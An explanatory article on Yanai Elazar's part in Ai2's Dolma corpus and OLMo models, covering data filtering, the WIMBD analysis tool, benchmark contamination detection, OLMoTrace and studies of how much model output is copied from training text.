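# Yanai Elazar's work on Dolma and OLMo, and the case for open training data

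## Dolma, OLMo and what Elazar contributed

Yanai Elazar is a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel who studies language models, especially the text they learn from. Before joining Bar-Ilan as an assistant professor in 2025, he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, and at the University of Washington. In 2024 Ai2 published papers on two projects he worked on: Dolma, a collection of about three trillion tokens of English text, and OLMo, a family of language models trained on it. Both papers have dozens of authors, and Elazar's contribution to each is small and fairly well documented. He lists interpretability, evaluation and data attribution (linking a model's behavior to particular training texts) as his research areas on his homepage, and singles out training data in a short biography.

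### Pretraining corpora and degrees of openness

A language model starts as a large set of random numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, a program shows the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (the unit of text a model reads, usually a word or part of a word). The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The program repeats this process over trillions of tokens from a large body of text called the pretraining corpus.

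Developers differ in how much of this they publish. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run the model and examine its internals, but the training data may stay private. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training). Researchers need the data and checkpoints to study where a behavior came from. For example, if a model recites a poem, the weights are enough to confirm that it can, but researchers need the training data to learn how often the poem appeared there, and the checkpoints to learn whether the model could already recite it halfway through training.

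In *Dolma*, the paper that documents the corpus, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) surveyed what the developers of leading models had disclosed about their training data. Meta had said that its open-weight model Llama 2 was trained on two trillion tokens, but had disclosed almost nothing about their sources. OpenAI had not given a corpus size for GPT-4, and the researchers knew "next to nothing" about the data behind Anthropic's Claude. Open corpora did exist, but the best known were small or did not fit the purpose. The Pile, on which the research group EleutherAI trained its fully open Pythia models, has 387 billion tokens. ROOTS, the corpus of the multilingual model BLOOM, has about 400 billion, of which only 30% are English.

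### How Ai2 built Dolma

Dolma draws on six kinds of source. The team started from about 200 terabytes of raw text and kept roughly 11.

| Source | Type | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | web pages | 3,734 | 2,479 |
| GitHub | code | 210 | 411 |
| Reddit | social media | 377 | 89 |
| Semantic Scholar | academic papers | 38.8 | 70 |
| Project Gutenberg | books | 0.056 | 6.0 |
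| Wikipedia, Wikibooks | encyclopedic | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Total | | 4,367 | 3,059 |

Web pages account for 81% of the tokens. Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The table uses the tokenizer from Meta's LLaMA. The GPT-NeoX tokenizer, on which Ai2 modeled OLMo's own, splits the same text into 2,668 billion tokens.

Soldaini and colleagues say they chose Dolma's sources to match other developers' recipes as far as these were known, so that findings on Dolma would carry over to models whose corpora outsiders can't see. Where no recipe was known, they compared models of 1.2 billion parameters trained on up to 150 billion tokens, with and without a given filtering step. Models that small need little enough compute to allow many such comparisons, but the team conceded that some choices might be wrong for larger ones.

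The web text went through the longest pipeline, in this order:

1. **Language filter.** A classifier scored each page for English, and the team kept pages with a score of at least 0.5. This cut 61.7% of the data by size. The same software, CCNet, also deleted paragraphs that recur across many pages, mostly headers and navigation menus. Together these steps took the web text from 175.1 terabytes to 27.7.
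2. **URL and document deduplication.** Common Crawl revisits pages, so the same address turns up in several of its snapshots. Dropping repeated addresses removed 53.2% of documents. Of the rest, 14.9% were empty or exact copies under another address, such as one news article in several online newspapers.
3. **Quality and content filters.** The quality rules look only at the form of a text. Most come from Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model: they reject, for instance, documents with fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000. Another rule, from the older web corpus C4, targets text whose lines do not end in punctuation. The content filters remove sentences that a classifier marks as hateful or obscene, and they mask some personal data.
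4. **Paragraph deduplication.** The last step removed 18.7% of paragraphs, such as the byline under every article by the same author. It came last because cutting paragraphs out of a page disturbs any filter that has to analyze the page afterwards.

Two of these decisions show how much judgment goes into a corpus, and outsiders would not normally learn of either if the corpus were closed. The team tried a strict and a lenient threshold for removing toxic sentences. The strict one removed 29 to 35% of the text and generally gave better models, while the lenient one removed 5.5 to 7.3%. They chose the lenient one because the strict one would have left them short of their target of two to three trillion tokens. They also objected to the customary name "quality filter", arguing that such filters select text by "inherently ideological" criteria.

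### The first OLMo release

*Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes the models that Ai2 trained on Dolma, one with 1 billion parameters and four variants with 7 billion. The variants differed in architecture, optimizer and hardware. Each model was trained on at least two trillion tokens. The training set was a two-trillion-token sample of Dolma, and the main 7B model was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, so its run went through the sample once and then began a second pass in a new order. Groeneveld and colleagues report two trillion tokens for the 1B model, whereas Soldaini and colleagues describe a longer schedule of about 3.1 trillion.

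The 7B model performed respectably by the standards of early 2024, averaging 69.3 on eight common multiple-choice and yes/no tests, against 70.5 for Llama 2 at the same size and 63.0 for the comparable Pythia model. A fully open model had to perform reasonably close to the open-weight ones, because otherwise researchers might learn little about their behavior by studying it.

Along with the final weights, Ai2 published the training code, the logs, the evaluation code, the chat versions with their own training data, and more than 500 checkpoints. The checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, or about 4 billion tokens. The code and weights are under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Ai2 also released tools for reconstructing the order of the training data, which are the least common part of the release. Researchers can use them to look up which texts the model was trained on at any step,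 and therefore which texts it had been trained on by a given checkpoint.

### Elazar's part

An appendix to the Dolma paper lists each person's tasks, including two for Elazar. He "identified repeating *n*-gram sequences" (an *n*-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive tokens or words). After the corpus was finished, he also ran WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?"), the analysis tool the team used to summarize and document the corpus's composition. He is first author on the paper that introduced WIMBD.

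The same appendix credits other people with most of the work a reader might attribute to him. Kyle Lo and Luca Soldaini led the project. Dirk Groeneveld wrote the deduplication software, Khyathi Chandu and Aakanksha Naik developed the toxicity filter, and Jesse Dodge and Ian Magnusson worked out how to remove evaluation texts from the corpus. In the third version of the OLMo paper, Groeneveld and colleagues list Elazar under the construction of the pretraining dataset and its tooling, but not under model training, evaluation or adaptation.

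According to the WIMBD analysis, Google's patent site is the largest web domain in Dolma by tokens, followed by the scientific publishers Nature and Frontiers. Sites ending in ".com" supply 63.6% of the web documents. Most documents date from 2020 to 2022. Some non-English text remains. The analysis classed 0.06% of documents as Chinese and could not identify the language of another 0.86%.

### The repeated-sequence filter

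Soldaini and colleagues do not say explicitly what happened to the repeated sequences that Elazar found. They were most likely removed under a rule in Dolma's datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origin and contents. The rule removes any document in which a token or sequence of tokens repeats more than 100 times. The repeats must be consecutive, because the team applied the rule to whole books, and any book contains the word "the" far more than 100 times.

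The link between Elazar's task and this rule is an inference. It fits the appendix, which lists his n-gram work under source-independent processing, since the rule covered web pages, books and academic papers alike. But the datasheet lists the rule among the quality filters, which Rodney Kinney, Zejiang Shen and Soldaini developed, according to the appendix. The cautious reading is that Elazar found the sequences and colleagues turned the finding into a filter.

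Suppose a company posts its 20,000-word annual report as a web page, and the conversion to plain text turns one empty table into "n/a n/a n/a" 140 times over. The Gopher rules would pass the report because they measure repetition as a share of the document, and here the share is tiny. The rule of 100 works by count, so it would drop the entire report, including the good prose. Such cases are rare. The rule tagged 0.003% of the characters in the web text, compared with 15.23% for the Gopher rules.

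*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), the report on the next generation of models, gives a reason to have a rule for even so small a share. Training a model means reducing its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The training program uses the gradient to adjust the parameters at each step, and the gradient's norm is the overall size of the change it indicates. In an earlier OLMo run, the loss had spiked many times, often just after a spike in the gradient norm. Larger models had more of these spikes, and at worst the instability could make a run fail. When the team examined the batches of text on which spikes had occurred, they found many long runs of repeated n-grams.

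Walsh and colleagues report that the relationship is inconsistent. A sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not in a smaller one trained on the same data, or in one ordering of the data but not after a reshuffle. The same sequences also appeared in batches without spikes. The researchers offer no mechanism, but they did compare two runs. When the training program ignored these sequences in computing the loss, many of the gradient spikes disappeared, though not all. A separate problem, the slow growth of the gradient norm over the whole run, did not change.

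For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues adopted a stricter rule than Dolma's. It drops every document with 32 or more successive repeats of an n-gram 1 to 13 tokens long, and the training program masks any that remain. Dolma's rule of 100 would have kept a page with 40 repeats, but the OLMo 2 rule drops it. Walsh and colleagues do not present their rule as a revision of Dolma's, and Elazar did not co-author the OLMo 2 paper.

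OLMo's developers could trace a spike to the exact text behind it because they had the batches. Developers of a closed model can do this too, but OLMo's published data order lets anyone do it.

### Why release the data

Soldaini and colleagues give two kinds of reason for openness about training data, and each requires something different. The first concerns people who build on a model or use it. Models tend to do better on tasks that resemble their training data, and they can pick up its social biases, so a user who knows the data can choose more sensibly. A good description of the corpus would largely meet that need, and Meta had provided one in its first LLaMA paper without releasing any data.

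The other reason is that some research requires the data itself, and a description is not enough. The studies they list include work on memorization (a model's reproduction of text from its training data), deduplication, and contamination (the presence of a benchmark's test items in the training data). Each of these requires searching the corpus for particular strings, or changing the corpus and training again. Walsh and colleagues later made the same point about models, arguing that open weights are only the end product of a long process and do not by themselves support many kinds of research into how models behave.

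Groeneveld and colleagues also argue that releasing models can save energy. They estimate that pretraining their 7B models took 239 megawatt-hours, which others need not use again if they can start from the published models. They acknowledge that people could misuse an open model, but say a stricter license for OLMo would have done little to reduce the overall risk because comparable models were already available under permissive licenses. This argument concerns model weights and leaves open whether publishing three trillion tokens of other people's writing carries risks of its own.

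Elazar briefly addressed that trade-off himself in a July 2025 post on Bluesky. He endorsed an essay on open machine learning and wrote that universities and open-source developers "should embrace transparency in data" despite the problems it brings (Elazar, 2025). He added that researchers should study and document those problems, not treat them as a signal to shut the whole effort down. He named neither Dolma nor OLMo, so the post is evidence of his general view, not of his reasons for joining either project.

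### What release cost, and what it leaves out

Publishing a corpus carries risks for its makers that training on it privately does not, and those risks changed what went into Dolma. The clearest example is Books3, a collection of books that Meta had used for LLaMA. Soldaini and colleagues left it out because it was at the center of lawsuits over copyrighted material in AI training. Dolma's books come from Project Gutenberg instead, and most are old enough to be in the public domain. They supply 6 billion of the corpus's three trillion tokens. Dolma is therefore poorly suited to studying what models learn from modern books, which is a central question in several of those lawsuits.

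The team also searched for personal data, using fixed text patterns to find e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. More accurate detectors were too slow for a corpus of this size. The team replaced each match with a placeholder in documents with five or fewer matches, and removed documents with more. The patterns did not cover names, home addresses or medical details. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of documents affected. The main text has 0.02% masked and 0.001% removed, while the datasheet has 0.05% tagged for masking and 0.11% for removal. In the team's experiments, the treatment of personal data made no difference to model performance.

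Ai2 released only the cleaned corpus for download. Researchers outside the institute may ask for access to the raw text, but for Common Crawl even Ai2 kept only plain text that had already passed the language filter. Users can find the original web pages in Common Crawl's archive through identifiers in Dolma. Finding the original Reddit posts is harder because the project that collected them stopped distributing them after Reddit changed its terms. Outsiders can therefore examine the text that the filters kept in detail, but it takes considerable work to see what was removed.

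The law on training models with copyrighted text was unsettled when Soldaini and colleagues wrote. Some American legal scholars thought it might count as fair use, and Israel and Japan allowed it, although Japan was reconsidering. The team knew that the web pages probably included copyrighted material and had no reliable way to find it at this scale. They justified the release by saying that all the sources were public and that other developers already trained on them. That explains why Dolma departed little from the field's existing practice, but it does not show that the practice is lawful, and they did not claim that it did.

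The paper is inconsistent even about Dolma's terms of use. Its conclusion lists the license as ODC-By, which mainly requires users to credit the source. But the datasheet describes restrictions on who may have access and a ban on discriminatory uses, neither of which is in ODC-By. The datasheet probably preserves the terms of an earlier license.

Nobody asked the people who wrote the text in Dolma for consent. They can fill in a form to have material by or about them removed, and Soldaini and colleagues accept that they would give up some reproducibility in cases of significant harm to individuals. A removal changes the corpus but not the models already trained on it, so each one makes the Dolma that researchers can download slightly more different from the text OLMo was trained on.

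## Finding benchmark test items in the training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare models. Its makers usually publish the questions, which then spread to web pages and code repositories, and from there into pretraining corpora. A model trained on the questions may answer from memory, in which case its score doesn't measure the skill the benchmark was meant to test. Anyone who has the corpus can search it for the questions, but Dolma is 11 terabytes, and reading all of it for each question would take too long.

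Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) introduced WIMBD in *What's In My Big Data?* to make such questions practical to answer. They applied it to ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes.

### Count and search

Count, one of WIMBD's two basic operations, goes through a whole corpus and tallies something, such as the number of documents from each web domain. Many processors each tally a share of the data, and the program adds up the results. If all the possible values fit in memory, the counts are exact.

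A large corpus often has too many different 10-grams to store in memory, and finding duplicates in C4 by comparing full texts would take over 800 gigabytes of memory. WIMBD instead turns each string into a hash, a short number computed from the text, and counts the hashes. Two different strings occasionally share a hash, and the program then adds their counts together, so its figures for the most common n-grams are upper bounds. For duplicate documents, the researchers repeated the count with a different random seed and found no discrepancy among more than 7 billion hashes.

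The search uses Elasticsearch, a search engine that lists the documents containing each word. Building this index takes days and keeping it running is expensive, but each query is then fast. Checking a benchmark of 500 items against C4 took 48 seconds. All the analyses of C4 took about 47 hours on one large machine and cost an estimated $443 plus search engine hosting, which a university group could afford.

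The sixteen analyses fall into four groups:

- **Basic statistics (seven):** size, web domains, address schemes such as https, suffixes such as .com, dates, server locations and languages.
- **Quality (three):** the most and least common n-grams, duplicates, and document lengths.
- **Social concerns (four):** benchmark contamination, personal data, toxic language, and the sentiment of sentences that mention gender, religion or race.
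- **Comparisons between corpora (two):** similarity of vocabulary, and shared documents.

### What the counts showed

About half the documents in RedPajama, a public reconstruction of LLaMA's training data, are duplicates. So are 54% of those in LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions in which "Front Cover" appears as a complete caption a million times. These figures count every document that has an identical copy. Keeping one copy of each text would remove about 26% of RedPajama's documents and 39% of LAION's. The Pile has the highest share of duplicates, 66%, but its makers repeated some sources on purpose.

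Another oddity is that nearly 1% of the documents in The Pile are exactly 8,194 characters long, because they come from a set of math problems cut off at that length. A more worrying finding is that mC4-en, a web corpus, contains an estimated 4 billion phone numbers.

Some of this work informed Dolma while the team was still building it. Elazar and colleagues report that WIMBD exposed "noisy" common n-grams and bugs in Dolma's first deduplication code. This makes it more likely that the team added Dolma's filter against repeated sequences because Elazar had identified them, though the paper does not mention the filter.

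The finished Dolma's mix of web addresses looks ordinary. Its .com share is 63.6%, within the 60.1% to 77.5% range of the five other corpora with recorded addresses. The small share of Dolma documents in no identifiable language may well include some English, because WIMBD also puts mixed-language documents in that group when its classifier has low confidence.

### How the contamination test works

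The test has four steps:

1. **Choose the benchmarks.** The researchers started from PromptSource, a repository of prompts for 279 datasets. They kept the 82 that they could download automatically, that had a test set, and whose items had at least two input fields.
2. **Take the inputs of each test item and leave out the answer.** Answers come in too many forms to match reliably. The same label may be "entailment" in one copy and "0" in another.
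3. **Search for a single document that contains every input field word for word.** The fields may come in any order, with anything between them.
4. **Compute the percentage.** This is the number of test items with at least one such document, divided by the number of test items.

COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning about cause and effect, has 500 items, each with a premise and two alternatives. An invented item might have the premise "The street was wet" and the alternatives "It had rained overnight" and "The shops were closed". A document counts as a match only if it contains all three sentences, whether or not it gives the right answer. C4 contained matches for 3 of the 500 items (0.6%), the web corpus OSCAR for 5 (1.0%), The Pile for 6 (1.2%) and RedPajama for all 500.

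The example also shows why the researchers required two fields to match. "The street was wet" must occur in thousands of documents that have nothing to do with COPA, so searching for a single short string would produce many false positives. Finding two or more exact strings in the same document is much better evidence that someone copied the benchmark.

Elazar and colleagues call their percentages an upper bound on exact-match contamination because the counts include documents that lack the answer. Total contamination could be higher, since the search misses copies with even one changed word. Of the 82 benchmarks, 15 reached 5% in at least one of the four corpora tested. Elazar and colleagues describe the other 67 as absent, but their results include small non-zero rates for many of them.

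### Benchmarks in Dolma

The same tool found far more in Dolma. Soldaini and colleagues report that Dolma contains six complete test sets: COPA, the Winograd Schema Challenge (a test of what pronouns refer to), SICK, a task from the 2014 SemEval competition, and the diagnostic sets of two benchmark collections, GLUE and SuperGLUE. These amount to four bodies of text, because the SemEval task used SICK's sentences and SuperGLUE's diagnostic set came from GLUE. Dolma also contains over 90% of the test items from each of four more sets, including the programming benchmark HumanEval and SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

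Many of the copies are in Dolma's code data, because people often store benchmarks in public GitHub repositories. The team had already dropped JSON and CSV files, two common formats for datasets, so these copies were presumably in other file types.

The team left the benchmarks in the corpus and excluded the contaminated ones from its own evaluation. This took little effort and kept known contamination from affecting the reported scores, but it also limited what the team could measure. Anyone else who tests a Dolma-trained model on HumanEval needs to know that the benchmark overlaps with the training data.

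The check may also have missed some benchmarks. The team evaluated its models on eight, but only three of them (BoolQ, PIQA and WinoGrande) are on WIMBD's published list of 82. If the team used the same list for Dolma, the check did not cover the other five, which include both parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

### Removing the Paloma texts

Paloma, a benchmark Elazar co-authored, measures a model's perplexity on text from hundreds of sources rather than its answers to questions. Perplexity is how poorly the model predicts each next token. Pretraining directly improves prediction of the training text, so even a modest overlap between that text and Paloma's could distort the result.

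The Dolma team did remove text from the corpus for this test. They loaded Paloma's paragraphs into a Bloom filter, a compact table that always matches a stored item but occasionally matches one that isn't there. They then flagged any Dolma paragraph longer than 13 words that matched. Before training the 1B OLMo model, they dropped every document with a flagged paragraph. This removed at most 0.02% of documents, so a few false matches hardly mattered.

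According to the datasheet, the team decontaminated versions 1.0 and 1.5 of the released corpus by removing the shared paragraphs, but did not decontaminate version 1.6, the one the paper documents. Users who train on 1.6 and want a fair Paloma score must repeat the removal themselves, with the tools Ai2 published.

### Searching larger corpora

WIMBD's index is about twice the size of the text it covers. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut this to 44% of the text's size with the FM-index, a data structure widely used in bioinformatics that compresses a text and indexes it at the same time. They indexed 46 terabytes in the equivalent of 50 days on one machine. But the compression makes it impractically slow to find documents that contain several separate strings, so this index is poorly suited to WIMBD's test.

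Their test uses only the question, or the reading passage if there is one. The program cuts this text into overlapping 50-character pieces, each starting one word after the last, and counts how many occur anywhere in the corpus. The researchers call an item "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces occur there. For example, a question with 34 of its 40 pieces in the corpus (85%) is dirty. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for six of the 24 benchmarks.

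| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 1.5 | 32.3 | 5.4 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus, 32.3% of ARC-Easy's test items appear. This makes the possible gap in Dolma's check more troubling, since both corpora draw on Common Crawl. HumanEval is almost entirely present in Dolma but absent from the Pile, which predates it, and from the other two corpora, which are web crawls without a separate GitHub collection like Dolma's. A developer who checked only the web text could wrongly conclude that HumanEval was safe to use.

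Short questions again cause false matches. "Where do you buy vegetables?", from a commonsense benchmark, matched unrelated dialogue. When Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the dirty items, it classified only 1 to 3% as false matches. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of dirty items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format.

The researchers also run a public bulletin that tracks contamination in new web crawls, and anyone can submit a benchmark to it. Earlier, the shared task of the 2024 CONDA workshop on data contamination gathered reports from many contributors. Elazar co-authored the resulting report (Sainz et al., 2024), but authorship alone does not establish what he did in the workshop.

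### Checking without the data

A developer can publish contamination figures while keeping its corpus private, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. According to Soldaini and colleagues' summary of the GPT-4 report, OpenAI searched the training data for exact substrings of test items and disclosed some contamination with BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. Such figures are useful, but outsiders cannot repeat the search, try a different matching rule, or check a benchmark that OpenAI left out.

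A recent case suggests that outside checks matter even when the developer is careful. Ai2 ran its own decontamination on Olmo 3, a later fully open model, and reported its score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published data and found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set word for word in a dataset for a later training stage. Nobody outside Ai2 could have found those copies by searching if the data had been closed. Ai2 has since fixed the error.

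Statistical tests are a partial substitute for searching the training data. They check a model's behavior for signs that it was trained on a benchmark, such as unusually high probabilities for the exact wording. One such test, CoDeC, measures how a model's confidence changes when the prompt includes other examples from the same dataset. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) notes that CoDeC requires no knowledge of the corpus. But it needs the model's token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

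When such a test finds nothing, the benchmark may be clean or the test may be too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how to tell these apart. Their key quantity is the test's efficacy, *e*: the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items. For a benchmark with *m* items, the smallest contaminated share that the test can reliably detect is roughly

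2.486 / (*e* × √*m*)

Here "reliably" means an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate. For an efficacy of 0.5 and a benchmark of 1,000 items, the formula gives 0.157, so the test would probably miss contamination below about 16%. With HumanEval's 164 items, the threshold rises to 39%. Halving the threshold takes four times as many items, and most benchmarks cannot grow that much. No test of a model's behavior can detect contamination if the model behaves identically on seen and unseen items.

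Even this formula was unreliable for small audits, failing in all nine settings that had passed the researchers' validity checks. A replacement method that simulates the audit in advance did better, but it overestimates how many items are needed and sometimes gives no answer. Shihab and colleagues also cite a study of 25 models by Zarzecki and colleagues (2026), in which existing tests gave the right result in only 201 of 335 cases (60%).

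Calibration is also a problem, because estimating *e* requires items known to be in the model's training data and comparable items known not to be. Outsiders rarely have these for a closed model. Shihab and colleagues used open models such as Pythia, and created some of the known training items by training the models further on a random half of a set of texts. So a test meant for closed data still depends on models whose training data researchers know or control.

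### Reworded copies

Even with access to the training data, neither WIMBD nor Infini-gram mini would find a French translation or a paraphrase of a test question, because either would share almost no strings with the original.

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for such copies in Olmo 3's data. They converted all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. For each test item, they took close matches and had language models judge whether the training text posed essentially the same problem. By this measure, every item in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best standard decontamination method removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and Olmo 3's own pipeline removed 5.8%.

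The 100% figure for MBPP should be read with caution. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which many programmers have done without knowing of MBPP. The definition of a duplicate also includes training examples that pose a more general problem. In a manual check, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At that rate, if errors were independent, an item with 100 candidates and no true duplicates would have a more than 99% chance of at least one false match. The researchers had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs, so the result depends heavily on that second pass. They call their results lower bounds because the search missed some real duplicates, but false positives inflate the figures.

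### Whether contamination raises scores

Finding a test item in the corpus does not prove that the model scored higher because of it. The item may have appeared only once among trillions of tokens, or without its answer. In the January 2025 crawl, 30.2% of the dirty items that Xu and colleagues examined appeared without their answers.

To measure directly how training on test items affects scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, whether the training items were exact copies or reworded ones. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the seen half and 9 on the unseen half, while reworded copies raised it by 2 and 7. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, so the model had learned more about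 the benchmark than about the general skill.

In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed in reworded MuSR items at 4 per 10,000, their estimate of the natural rate of such duplicates. Scores on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points. But they had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so the test estimates what contamination could do, not what it did to Olmo 3's score. The extra training also came at the end, when it may have more effect than it would early in pretraining. For the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training items, and better solutions gave larger gains, so some of the improvement may come from the solutions rather than exposure to the questions.

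## Tracing a model's output back to its training text

A search of the training data can also start from something a model wrote. Suppose a model asked for a Tolkien-style story writes "I'm going on an adventure". It may have copied the line, or it may have produced a common phrase that only sounds familiar. A web search can't settle this, because some pages went online after training and the corpus may contain text that has since disappeared from the web. A claim that the model invented the line is even harder to check, because you would have to show that the line appears nowhere in trillions of tokens.

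Anyone can check whether OLMo's output appears in its training data. For example, Ai2's tool OLMoTrace found one line of the model's output word for word in a piece of Hobbit fan fiction it was trained on.

### How OLMoTrace works

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights the parts of a model's response that also occur in its training data and shows the documents that contain them. The paper lists Liu and Blanton as core contributors and Elazar among five people credited with research. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, with 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining and all later training stages.

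The search relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. It works like a dictionary in which every word of every document begins an entry. In one of the paper's examples, OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," as part of a longer response. The tool processes such a response in five steps:

1. It finds the longest matches. Starting from each token in turn, the program looks up where the rest of the response would stand in the sorted list. The full text starting at "The space needle" is not in the corpus, but its nearest neighbor in the list begins with the same words, and the match ends where the two diverge, here after the comma. The program then drops matches inside longer ones, such as "built for the 1962 World Fair,". No match may continue past the end of a sentence or line.
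2. It keeps the most unusual matches. The program multiplies together the corpus frequencies of a match's tokens, so long matches with rare words get the lowest values. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match. If there are more, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping matches into one highlight, and excerpts from the same document into one entry.
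5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that favors documents sharing many words, especially rare ones, with the query. The query here is the user's prompt plus the response.

The user sees 80 tokens around each match and can open a longer excerpt, usually with the address of the original web page. In the Space Needle example, the user can see who made the claim and judge whether to trust them. The match shows only that the sentence was in the training data, and the source may be wrong.

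In a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds. Liu and colleagues checked that GPT-4o's relevance ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's, then had it rate the documents. It judged 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant, and 55% of the top five. So nearly half of the first five documents a user sees share some wording with the response but are not really about the same thing.

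### How much of a model's text is new

OLMoTrace examines one response at a time. To find out how much models copy in general, researchers need to compare many generated texts with human writing. Elazar is second author of two 2024 studies that do this, one on word sequences and one on grammar.

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) measures *n*-novelty, the share of a text's n-grams that never occur in the training corpus. "The cat sat on Mars" has four two-word sequences, so if only "on Mars" is missing from the corpus, its 2-novelty is 25%. The study tests the eight Pythia models rather than OLMo. These models have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on The Pile.

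The search tool Rusty-DAWG stores the corpus as a graph. It follows a text through the graph and finds, for each token, the longest passage ending there that also appears in the corpus. Search time does not depend on the size of the corpus, but the graph needs about four times as much memory as a suffix array.

Each model generated 500 texts of 1,000 tokens without a prompt. For human text, the researchers first tried documents held out from The Pile, but a quarter of these shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set. They instead used Reddit posts and scientific papers from Dolma that were written after The Pile was collected, and they used Dolma for nothing else in the study.

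| Length of sequence (tokens) | New in Pythia-12B's text (%) | New in human text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 93 | 98 |
| 100 | 99 | 100 |

For sequences longer than four tokens, the model's text was less novel than the human text, though the great majority of its 10-token sequences were still new. Many of the copied passages were software licenses and standard code. One 64-token sequence from the Apache license occurs 45,000 times in The Pile. The human sample consisted of Reddit posts and papers, which contain little code, so some of the gap may be due to the kind of text rather than a greater tendency to copy.

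Larger models copied more from their training text. The longest match ending at each token averaged 4.2 tokens for the smallest model and 6.2 for the largest, compared with 4.7 for human text. The sampling method mattered at least as much as model size. Temperature controls how strongly the program favors the model's most probable tokens, and lowering it to 0.5 cut the share of 10-token sequences that were novel from 93% to 71%. Measurements of copying are therefore hard to interpret without the sampling settings.

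Merrill and colleagues noted that gibberish also counts as novel, and left the question of quality to later work. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, studied that question using two OLMo models and their training corpora. They asked 26 professional writers to rate expressions in human and AI-written fiction. For the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty, the writers did not judge the expression creative in about 91% of ratings. This figure overstates the measure's weakness, because the writers rarely called any expression novel (7% of ratings), and expressions with higher n-gram novelty did have better odds of being judged creative. More tellingly, the OLMo models' more novel expressions were less likely to make sense in context, which was not true of human writing. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025)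 therefore scores OLMo and Pythia on a combination of originality and quality that is low if either is low.

### Repeated grammatical templates

A model can also repeat a grammatical pattern without repeating the words. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same sequence of parts of speech: article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024), Shaib, Elazar and colleagues call such a sequence a template if it recurs often in a collection of texts. In practice, they treated the 100 most frequent sequences as templates.

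They tested OLMo and seven models whose training data is not public. When the models summarized movie reviews, 95% of the summaries contained at least one six-word template, compared with 38% of human-written texts. The gap was smaller for medical reviews, which follow a formula anyway, with 88% for the models and 83% for humans.

The researchers could look for the origin of the templates only for OLMo. They tagged the parts of speech in a random 10-billion-token sample of Dolma and used WIMBD to list its 50,000 most common six-word patterns. They found 75% of OLMo's templates in the pretraining data, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. The paper's abstract gives 76% and 35%, and presents the second figure as the rate for human-authored text, which does not match the experiment.

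"Found" probably means found among those 50,000 patterns, since almost any ordinary pattern should occur somewhere in 10 billion tokens. The comparison also favors the templates, because they are frequent by definition, unlike the random sequences, and patterns that are frequent in one body of English tend to be frequent in others. The most frequent patterns in human-written reviews would have been a fairer control.

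OLMo's checkpoints provide better evidence that the templates come from pretraining. At the first checkpoint, after about 4 billion tokens, the model predicted six-word sequences that fit the templates much better than it predicted other six-word sequences (perplexity of about 200 versus 500). Chat training came much later, so it cannot have introduced the templates.

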